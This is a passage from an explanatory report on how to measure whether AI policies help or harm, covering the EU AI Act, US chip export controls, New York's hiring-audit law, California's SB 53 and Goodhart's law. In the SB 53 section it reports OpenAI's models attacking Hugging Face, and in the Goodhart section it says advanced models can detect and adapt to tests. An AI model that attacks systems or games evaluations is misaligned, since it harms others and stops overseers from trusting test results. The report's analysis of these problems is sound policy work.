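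None of the Act's requirements applied by 2023, so if the Act caused the fall, founders or investors would have been reacting to what they expected. Brookings' *regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues that the evidence of harm is stronger for uncertainty about rules than for the rules themselves. If so, start-up formation should recover once companies know what they have to do. The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems makes this harder to test, because it delays the costs but also prolongs the uncertainty.

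A longer period can change the result considerably. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports the median value of an AI activity index across 27 countries:

| Years | Median index value in each year |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 3.30, 1.48, 3.43 |
| 2021–2023 | −1.31, −4.93, −4.32 |
| 2024–2025 | 6.80, 7.96 |

The average fell by 6.3 points between 2018–20 and 2021–23, but by only 1.9 points if the second period is extended to 2025. Neither figure is an estimate of the Act's effect, because there is no comparison group. The level before 2021 also depends on which version of the index the researcher uses, so the fall is less robust than the rise after 2023.

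Investment totals are also unstable because a few very large deals can determine whether a region appears to be growing. Such deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. By one count, IT infrastructure received 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28 per cent when the count was limited to EU members.

Researchers must also choose when the "after" period begins. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, marks two dates for the GDPR, its announcement in 2016 and its application from 2018. American investors made about 80 deals a month with European ventures in 2014 and about 50 after the law took effect, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to 350. If investors pulled back as soon as the EU announced the law, a study that used 2018 as its starting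 point would count two affected years in the "before" period. The AI Act has more possible starting points because its duties take effect in stages.

### Share prices and healthcare

The event study *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that companies that both had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns when the Commission proposed the Act. The effect was stronger for companies involved in high-risk AI and for those with earlier experience of compliance. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", a familiarity with EU regulation that helps a company cope with new rules.

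This compares some companies with others, so it does not show whether the Act raised the value of the average company. A rise in share prices is also not necessarily good for the public, since investors may have expected smaller or less experienced rivals to leave the market. The paper also finds that well-established companies expanding in AI earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there. They may have served customers better or faced less competition. In a separate set of 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024, references to the AI Act and similar EU rules made no significant difference to share prices.

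Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied AI in healthcare by measuring approvals of AI medical devices, new patent filings, and venture capital for healthcare start-ups over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, except that average values in OECD data differed between EU and other countries. They conclude that the Act did not reduce the number of approved devices, contrary to earlier predictions.

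A statistically insignificant result could still be compatible with a sizeable fall, especially in a small field with few approvals a year. The difference in the OECD data is also hard to interpret, because average values may already have differed before 2021. New EU rules for all medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it will be hard to separate their effects in any study that uses the proposal as its starting point.

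### What companies report

*Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 per cent of American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or weakened features to comply.

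The question was about regulation in general, so the 16-point difference includes the effects of the GDPR and everything else that distinguishes the two markets. The companies also had to estimate what would have happened without the rules, and they belong to an industry that wants fewer rules. Their answers are probably more reliable on whether they removed a feature than on how much faster they would have grown without the rules.

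The withdrawal of a product is easier to verify. On 27 April 2026 OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, became unavailable in the EU and the United Kingdom. OpenEvidence had reported some 18 million clinical consultations a month, and its notice cited "regulatory uncertainty" related to the AI Act, according to *The Need for Regulatory Certainty on Medical AI* (De Angelis, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026). Doctors lost a tool they had been using, and that loss would not appear in patent or start-up figures. It is less clear how much of the loss to attribute to the Act, because the service also became unavailable in the United Kingdom, where the Act is not law. Whether patients were worse off depends on how accurate the tool was and what doctors used instead.

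Developers' own records are another source of evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines explicit references to the Act on Hugging Face, in model and dataset descriptions, user discussions and notes on file changes. It observes that little is known about how this community is responding in practice. Such references can show that developers are changing their documentation, which is closer to the Act's requirements than a patent is, but not whether the documented models have become safer.

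### How all the results could be right

Suppose the prospect of the Act raised the cost of starting an AI company but hardly affected large companies that already had compliance departments. There would be fewer start-ups, but patenting would continue because large companies file many of the patents. Experienced companies would become more valuable because they expected fewer competitors. Healthcare might show no change because its developers were used to strict rules. Every result would then be correct, and the Act would be harming competition without reducing the number of inventions.

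Alternatively, the Act may have had almost no effect so far. American start-ups may have benefited more from the generative AI boom, EU subsidies may have supported patenting, and investors may have valued experience in Europe for other reasons. Comparing types of start-up would help to show whether the Act is responsible. If it is, start-up formation should have fallen most in areas such as hiring and credit, where the Act imposes heavy duties, and least in areas it barely regulates. A similar fall everywhere would suggest another cause.

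Supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated purposes, so a real fall in start-ups could count as a backfire. Its other purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but none of these studies measures effects on those. Their data would look the same whether an Act that discouraged 500 start-ups had prevented thousands of injuries or none. Most of the studies also measure responses to the Act's announcement, because few of its duties applied during the years studied.

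### The aims of the chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The department said China could use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The month before, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

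The controls could achieve one of these aims without achieving the other. A small number of smuggled chips might meet an army's needs while Chinese companies as a whole fall further behind. Critics often judge the controls by whether China can build good AI models at all, but neither aim requires preventing that.

The controls have also changed repeatedly, so a result from one period may not apply to another. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 in 2022 and the H800 in 2023, which stayed just within the limits. The US government restricted both chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the weaker H20. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, then said in July that it would grant them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue,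 and the Commerce Department published conditions the following month.

### Facts that fit more than one story

Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is strong evidence that the controls restricted his access to chips he wanted, because a Chinese executive gains little by exaggerating the controls' success. But developers almost everywhere want more chips, so his statement does not show how much of the shortage the controls caused.

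DeepSeek nevertheless released models in December 2024 and January 2025 that came close to the best American ones on many tests. It reported training the first on 2,048 H800 chips at a cost of about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Critics said this proved that the controls had failed. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had used chips the original rules allowed, so its success was evidence of a loophole in those rules. Chinese developers have continued to release strong models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026.

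In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private estimates were considerably higher, partly because Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain parts made in Taiwan. Rising output may be a response to the controls, but China had already announced a plan for self-sufficiency in 2015.

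The Chinese government has itself limited purchases from Nvidia. In July 2025 it questioned the company about supposed security flaws in the H20, and in September it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. American restrictions may have convinced officials that foreign supply was unreliable, or they may have always meant to replace Nvidia once Huawei's chips were good enough.

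Smuggling shows that enforcement is incomplete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The smuggling is also evidence of a shortage, because people would not pay extra for illegal chips, or risk prison to supply them, if they could easily buy enough legally.

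### Success, mixed results or backfire

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, argued in December 2025 that the controls were working and should remain. He estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to about 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips faster and making far more of them. His conclusion assumes that without controls Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's best chips in very large numbers, and that Huawei would develop at about the same speed as it has. His forecast would be wrong if Huawei's output grew faster than Nvidia's for several years. If Chinese companies had free access to American chips and their total computing power barely rose, that would show he was wrong about the controls.

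Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, takes a more mixed view. In 2025 he credited the controls with helping the United States gain a large lead in some parts of the competition, particularly the quantity of computing power, but noted that Chinese models were still good and questioned whether the lead would last. On this view, without the controls, Chinese models would be about as good as they are now, but China could run them for many more customers at home and abroad. This view would look too pessimistic about the controls if Chinese models fell steadily behind as training required more computing power, and too generous if Chinese companies could serve customers as cheaply and widely as American ones despite having fewer chips.

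After DeepSeek's release, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution saw evidence that US chip export controls were backfiring. He argued that limiting access to chips had given Chinese developers a reason to use them more efficiently. This assumes that they would have made slower progress on efficiency with plenty of chips. The assumption would be weaker if developers with plenty of chips discovered similar methods just as quickly. Even if the controls did prompt the discoveries, American companies can copy published methods and apply them on many more chips. The controls backfire in the way Villasenor describes only if the gain in efficiency is larger than the loss of computing power and rivals cannot easily copy the methods.

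Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years and that the restrictions had encouraged local competitors. Nvidia has a large commercial interest in the question, having recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion after the H20 restriction. Market share is also a poor measure of whether the controls failed, since a ban on selling the best chips is bound to reduce it.

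Huang's argument is stronger if, without the controls, Chinese developers would have kept using Nvidia's chips and software, leaving Huawei with few customers and the United States with more influence. Beijing's limits on purchases are some evidence against that, because China may not accept dependence even when Washington permits the sales. The evidence against it would be stronger if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely and Huawei's sales kept growing just as fast. Huang's case would be stronger if Huawei lost most of its customers once they had free access to Nvidia's chips, or if Huawei's chips, developed while the controls limited competition, began to replace Nvidia's in other countries.

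### Why the early evidence cannot settle it

Export controls can produce the same evidence for years whether they are succeeding or backfiring. Suppose, using invented figures, that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10 itself, with domestic production growing by 20 per cent a year. Controls cut imports to 20 units but make domestic production grow faster.

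| Year | Without controls | With controls, production grows 30% a year | With controls, production grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 117 | 42 | 54 |
| 6 | 130 | 68 | 134 |
| 9 | 152 | 126 | 404 |

At a growth rate of either 30 or 50 per cent, China has less than half the computing power in year three that it would have had without the controls. The controls begin to backfire in year six if the rate is 50 per cent, and in year eleven if it is 30 per cent. A researcher would need to know how fast domestic production is growing and how fast it would have grown without the controls, but can observe only the first.

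People who agree on the growth rates could still disagree about the policy. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within five years would value the early lead highly and might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later, while someone who expects the competition to last decades would give the later years more weight.

The methods that economists use on the AI Act are difficult to apply to chip export controls. No combination of other countries has a technology industry like China's, and a comparison with the United States fails because the controls affect American companies too. Comparing developers within China is more promising. Some rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, while others rely on Huawei's at home. If the quality of their models was similar before the controls and diverged afterwards, the difference would be some evidence of how much the lack of Nvidia chips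 affected quality. The evidence would be imperfect because the developers that can afford to rent abroad are probably stronger in other ways.

Analysts can also learn from changes in the rules. If the United States allows more sales and Chinese companies are free to buy, analysts can see whether orders for Huawei's chips fall and whether Chinese developers train larger models. A sharp fall in orders would support Huang's claim that the controls had protected a competitor, and much larger models would support McGuire's claim that the controls had been holding China back. If both happen, the controls would have slowed China's developers while strengthening its chip industry.

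## Indicators that could reveal harm

Orders for Huawei's chips would respond to a change in US export rules within months, long before anyone could tell whether the controls had strengthened China's chip industry. These orders are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters, and a leading indicator, because they change before the outcome does. People who run AI policies need leading indicators because harm shows up late and in small numbers, but the earliest indicators are usually the weakest evidence of harm.

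### From compliance to final outcomes

Once the duties in the invented Testing Act apply, five kinds of evidence would appear, roughly in this order:

- Compliance, within months. Officials can count the developers that have sent models to a laboratory.
- The behaviour of companies, within a year or two. Developers hire or dismiss safety staff, delay products or move abroad, and their customers keep or drop their own checks.
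- Political reaction, often around the next election. Parties take sides, and legislators propose to strengthen the Act or repeal it.
- Incidents and near misses, from about the second year. Near misses are more common than accidents, so a change in their number is easier to detect.
- Final outcomes, after five years or more. These include deaths, financial losses and the number of developers left in the market.

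The order isn't fixed, since a political reaction can begin before a law passes. Early evidence can also mislead. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed, a minimum safety level for the specialist's products could reduce total safety. With the minimum at 0.40, an official who watched only the specialist would have recorded full compliance and a 60 per cent increase in effort. The damage was visible only in the developer's behaviour, which the rule did not cover.

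The table suggests an indicator for each route by which governance efforts can do damage. The delays are rough judgements.

| Route of damage | Indicator | Data source | Likely delay | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Developers' own safety spending after a rule for downstream companies | Company accounts, job advertisements | 1–2 years | Testing became cheaper |
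| False assurance | Customers' own checks on models that have passed an official test | Surveys of buyers, insurers' questionnaires | 1–2 years | The checks only repeated the official test |
| Displacement | Share of domestic users who rely on unsupervised developers | Web traffic, model downloads | Months | Those developers' models became better or cheaper |
| Backlash | Gap between the parties on AI bills unrelated to the campaign | Votes in the legislature, repeated polls | 1–4 years | The parties were moving apart on everything |
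| Concentrated power | Number of developers still releasing advanced models | Release records, revenue figures | 2–5 years | Training became more expensive |
| A weak rule blocks a better one | Support for stricter bills after the first law | Bills and lists of their sponsors | 1–4 years | The first law solved the problem |
| Safety work speeds up AI | Use of safety methods to make products more capable | Technical papers, release notes | Months to years | Companies already had similar methods |

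An analyst can often test an innocent explanation for a warning sign by comparing groups. Suppose developers spend less on safety after a country sets minimum standards for companies that adapt AI models to medicine. If the reason is that testing has become cheaper, developers that sell mainly to banks should be spending less too. If developers are instead leaving the work to the medical companies, spending should have fallen mainly among the developers that supply those companies.

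### What makes an indicator usable

Dutch water engineers have thought about this problem because dikes and dams can take decades to plan and build. The Delta Programme, the national plan for protecting the Netherlands from floods and drought, lists actions for the next few years and options for later, and a group of ten experts watches for signs that the later options are needed. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, use five criteria to choose what the group should monitor:

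- Measurable: somebody can observe the indicator and the value that counts as a warning.
- Timely: the warning leaves enough time to prepare and carry out a response.
- Reliable: false alarms and missed alarms are both unlikely.
- Convincing: the people who must act believe the warning, because they trust its source and it fits what else they know.
- Connected: the warning reaches an institution that has the power to respond.

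These criteria often conflict. Flood damage is a convincing indicator because the programme exists to prevent it, but floods are rare and their cost also depends on how much people have built in their path. Sea level gives an earlier and clearer signal, though it is further from what voters care about. Haasnoot and colleagues found similar trade-offs among the events they could count. For example, storm-surge barriers seldom close, but alarms that one might have to close are more frequent, so a change in their number is likely to show up sooner. Near misses could serve the same purpose in AI.

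The Dutch group also estimated in advance how long some indicators would take to show a change. In simulations of strong warming, half the runs showed a statistically significant trend in the yearly shortage of rain by a date between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to appear. Officials could make the same calculation for an AI law before they decide what to count. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) adds completeness and parsimony as criteria, so a good set of indicators should cover the important changes without being too large to use.

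Suppose the small country from the earlier example introduces a safety rule for downstream companies. Officials are considering two indicators.

| Criterion | Developers' own safety spending | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly, because each company decides what to call safety | Yes, if the law defines an incident well and companies report |
| Timely | Yes, budgets change every year | No, detecting a rise of half takes about nine years |
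| Reliable | No, unless officials can rule out cheaper testing | No, because changes in reporting also change the count |
| Convincing | To specialists, but probably not to ministers | Yes |
| Connected | Only if the regulator also has powers over developers | Yes, if the regulator can inspect companies after an incident |

Neither is good enough to decide whether to keep the rule. A fall in spending would still justify asking developers for an explanation, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. They propose calling a signal strong if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, moderate at 5 to 15 per cent and weak at up to 25 per cent, and using weak signals to start research or preparations. By that standard, six incidents in the small country's first year would be a weak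 signal, which would justify studying the law but not repealing it.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Even a simple compliance count can be hard to interpret. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the law was one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

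For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many should have published something, a result they called "null compliance". The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 5 per cent if all 391 used covered tools, 60 per cent if 30 did, and 100 per cent if only 18 did.

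An employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law, or may not use a tool that the law covers. It may also have avoided the law, either by giving up its tool or by giving managers enough say in each decision that the law no longer covers the tool. Widespread non-compliance would make the law ineffective, while non-coverage would mean it applies to fewer employers than its supporters expected. Avoidance could help applicants if employers abandon biased tools, or harm them if the managers who take over are more biased than the tools were.

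More research could distinguish between these explanations. Software vendors' customer lists would show how many employers use hiring tools, and inspecting a random sample of employers without a published audit would find some that are breaking the law. Records from before 2023 would show which employers have since dropped a tool or changed how they use it.

The city agency responsible for the law reviewed some employers, but its figures were also unreliable. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for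 employers, the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one.

Those 17 are only potential violations, but the difference shows how much a count of violations depends on who looks for them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. If it becomes as thorough as the auditors, recorded violations could rise more than tenfold without any employer behaving worse. Someone who judged the law by that count would think it was failing when enforcement had improved.

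Published audits are easy to count and appear soon after the law applies. But their number is an unreliable indicator because nobody knows how many there should be. So far, the audits have also been poorly connected to any institution that acts on them. Even if every employer published one, the count would not show whether fewer applicants faced discrimination.

### Incident reports in California

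California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is supposed to produce better information about the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it requires developers to disclose evidence that can inform later policies. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

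Little or none of this information seems to have reached the public in the law's first year. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) explains that the state will share them with the governor and legislators, possibly with parts removed. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

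Short reporting deadlines do not guarantee that outsiders learn about incidents quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists limits shorter than California's usual 15 days: 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act and, in the EU's voluntary code of practice, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But a researcher in California may wait a year or more for a summary of an incident that the state heard about within two weeks.

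The state may not hear about every incident either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A company that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but only if someone discovers the failure. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection, which makes a tip from inside a company less likely.

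The public has learned more through other channels. OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

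Bonta's figure is an allegation by one side in a court case. It evidently uses a broader definition of an incident than SB 53 does, since it includes an attack that SB 53 did not cover. The first summaries in 2027 could therefore contain far fewer than 80 incidents even if Bonta is right and every developer has obeyed the law. There will be no earlier summaries to compare them with, so it will take at least another year to see a trend, and longer if California changes the definition.

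The lawsuit nevertheless shows how an indicator can be connected to someone with the power to act on it. Bonta acted under laws that were not written for AI. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that existing authorities might not need new AI-specific powers to deal with many of the risks that an incident-reporting system uncovers. That works only if the reports reach those authorities with enough detail to act on. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

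### When the proxy improves and people die

More complete reports would not help if officials were watching the wrong indicator. In the 1980s, doctors often treated heart attack survivors who had extra, irregular heartbeats with drugs that reduced the number of those beats. Survivors with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also save lives.

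The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Doctors first gave patients the drugs to find out whether their irregular beats could be suppressed. They then randomly assigned patients who had responded to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

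| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose the most.

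A doctor could see on a heart monitor that the drugs were working. But among 50 such patients, the doctor could expect about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and two without them, a difference too small to notice, especially when the patients were already ill. As in the Cambridge-Somerville study, researchers found the harm by comparing similar people who had and had not received the treatment.

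To see why the proxy failed, divide the effect of an action into two parts:

total effect = (change in the proxy × effect of the proxy on the outcome) + effect by other routes.

The drugs greatly reduced the proxy, irregular heartbeats. But these beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would achieve little. The drugs also had a second effect, probably provoking more dangerous rhythms in some patients, and the heart monitor could not show how large that effect was.

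The share of models that pass the laboratory's tests could mislead parliament in the same way. The tests measure only models, so the share would stay the same if customers dropped their own checks and incidents rose.

Before relying on a proxy, officials should therefore look for cases in which a similar policy changed the proxy and the outcome changed with it. A correlation between the two is not enough, as the heart patients showed. AI policy has few such cases so far, so for now a good result on a proxy is only weak evidence that a policy is working.

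### Goodhart's law

Proxies can also fail when people gain from a good score, though nobody in the heart trial was trying to make the monitor readings look good. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and it is now known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), by Urs Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the law to AI.

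Volkswagen engineers, for example, wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A regulator who looked at the test results would have thought the emissions rules were working, but the results measured how well the company had adapted to the test and gave little information about air quality.

AI developers could cheat in the same way, but scores can also mislead when nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard tests had ended up in GPT-4's training data, so a high score might partly reflect familiarity with the questions. Advanced models can also recognise when they are being tested and, according to Gasser and co-authors, detect the test's purpose. Since developers use test results to train and improve models, a model can adapt to the tests without anyone telling it to, whereas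 in most other fields a person has to study a test and decide how to beat it.

Local Law 144 lets employers improve their audit scores without improving their tools. Its audits compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may exclude some past data, such as data from particular periods, as long as they disclose it. Suppose a tool assesses 100 men and 100 women in spring and the same numbers in autumn. It selects 30 men in each season, but 15 women in spring and 27 in autumn. Over the whole year, women's selection rate is 70 per cent of men's. In an audit of the autumn alone, it would be 90 per cent. The tool would be no fairer, and only readers who noticed the disclosure would know that the figure left out the spring.

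Gasser and co-authors argue that all measures lose their value under enough pressure, and that regulators should treat this loss as information. If scores on a safety test suddenly near the maximum, or all the leading models score about the same, the test may no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If scores improve but harm in real use does not fall, the test probably no longer measures what matters. They want an independent body to keep checking for these signs. At present, regulators would often have little evidence of harm in real use to compare with the scores. A March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the essay cites, found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release are much less developed than pre-release tests.

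The essay's claim that measures inevitably decay may be too strong. How fast a measure decays depends on how much people gain from a better number and how hard it is to get one without real improvement. A company can easily train a model on test questions, but would find it much harder to hide deaths from a hospital's records. The essay also recommends that regulators rely less on fixed numbers and more on regular reviews by engineers, independent researchers and affected users. These reviewers could notice harms that the numbers don't measure, but the reviews could also let a policy's supporters reinterpret every bad result. Fixing a number in advance at least makes it harder to change the standard afterwards.

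### Several indicators from different sources

One remedy is to use several indicators that would fail for different reasons. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a law does harm, and two indicators each give a warning that is twice as likely if the law does harm as if it doesn't. If the warnings are independent, the pair is four times as likely if the law does harm, and the probability of harm rises to 50 per cent. If both rest on the same company reports, the second may add nothing, in which case the probability rises only to 33 per cent. A company's decision about what to disclose can, for example, change both its incident count and its safety score. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore such overlaps will become overconfident.

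Some indicators should also be outside the policymakers' control. In New York, students and state auditors found problems that the city agency's own reviews had largely missed. The city's supervision of its own AI use has a similar weakness. A later report by the comptroller raised concerns that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State New York, 2026). Court records, insurance claims and hospital data can serve as outside checks on AI laws because other people collect them for other purposes. Outsiders have interests too, as Bonta does in his lawsuit, but they are less likely to share the policymakers' reasons for wanting good news.

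More indicators also mean more false alarms. If officials watch five independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless policy will set off at least one of them 23 per cent of the time. A single warning is therefore a reason to investigate. Officials should decide before they see the data how many warnings, and what kind, would justify stronger action.

For Local Law 144, a short list of indicators might draw on random inspections of employers, sales figures for vendors' hiring tools, and experiments in which researchers send out matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. The inspections would measure compliance, and the sales figures would help reveal avoidance of the law. The experiments would come closest to measuring discrimination, whether or not an employer uses an algorithm, and the city could not influence their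 results by changing how it counts violations. Researchers would still need to run them outside New York to see whether discrimination had changed there too.

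## Whether to act, wait or stop

Testing Local Law 144 with inspections and matched job applications would take a year or more. A legislature considering a similar law has to decide whether to pass it now or wait for the results, and a city that already has such a law has to decide whether to keep it in the meantime.

### The value of finding out first

Suppose a new law has a 75 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 25 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm, compared with not passing it. (These figures are invented.) Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

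0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

If parliament has to decide today, it should pass the law, with an expected result of 2.5 units. If it could first learn for certain whether the law is good, it would pass only a good one, and its expected result would be 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 units. The difference of 5 units is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose parliament could run a pilot, a small-scale trial that correctly identifies a good or a harmful law 80 per cent of the time. It would then pass the law only after a favourable verdict, with an expected result of

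0.75 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.

The pilot is therefore worth 2.5 units. That value falls quickly as the pilot becomes less accurate. If its verdict were right only 60 per cent of the time, the law would still be worth passing after an unfavourable verdict, so parliament would gain nothing from the pilot even if it were free.

Parliament could instead watch a neighbouring state that has already passed the same law. Assume the neighbour averages four serious incidents a year if the law is good and six if it is harmful. As calculated earlier, a harmful law would lead to nine or more incidents in a year only 15 per cent of the time, and a good law 2 per cent of the time. If parliament drops the law only when the count reaches nine, a year of watching adds about 0.6 units.

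| What parliament learns before deciding | Expected result | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0 |
| One year of incidents next door, dropping the law at nine | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| One year of incidents next door, dropping the law at six | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| The verdict of a pilot that is 80 per cent accurate | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| The truth | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The same count is twice as valuable if parliament drops the law at six incidents instead of waiting for statistical significance. The law is no longer worth keeping once the probability of harm passes one in three, and six incidents raise that probability from 25 to 34 per cent.

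Waiting is worthwhile only if these gains exceed what the delay loses. Suppose AI changes so fast that the law will be obsolete in four years, and the law's effects are spread evenly over that time. Each year of waiting then loses a quarter of what the law would have achieved. A one-year pilot is still better than acting now, yielding 3.75 units rather than 2.5, but a two-year pilot only matches acting now. Watching the neighbour for a year yields 2.7 units if parliament drops the law at six incidents, but only 2.3, less than acting now, if the threshold is nine. A test with good statistical power would take nine years, and the law would be obsolete before it finished.

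Waiting can improve a decision only if someone uses the time to learn something that could change it. For example, the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. If nobody learns anything in the meantime that could change those rules, the postponement only delays their benefits and burdens.

Parliament can use the same threshold to decide whether to repeal a law already in force. If repeal costs nothing, it should repeal this one when the probability of harm exceeds one in three, even if the law is still more likely to do good than harm. If repeal would cost 3 units, for instance because companies would have to redesign their products again, the threshold rises to 43 per cent. Money that companies have already spent on compliance makes no difference, because repeal would not return it.

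### Decisions that are hard to reverse

So far, the example has assumed that parliament cannot reverse its decision. Economists worked out how much this matters by studying wilderness, which a developer can destroy in a year and nobody can fully restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that preserving such land has extra value if people will later learn more about what it is worth.

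Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. If the owner preserves it at first, *P* is the later benefit of continuing to preserve it and *D* is the later benefit of developing it. The option value is

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]),

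where E means the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning the benefits and then choosing, and the second is what the owner can expect by choosing in advance. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always make the same choice as before.

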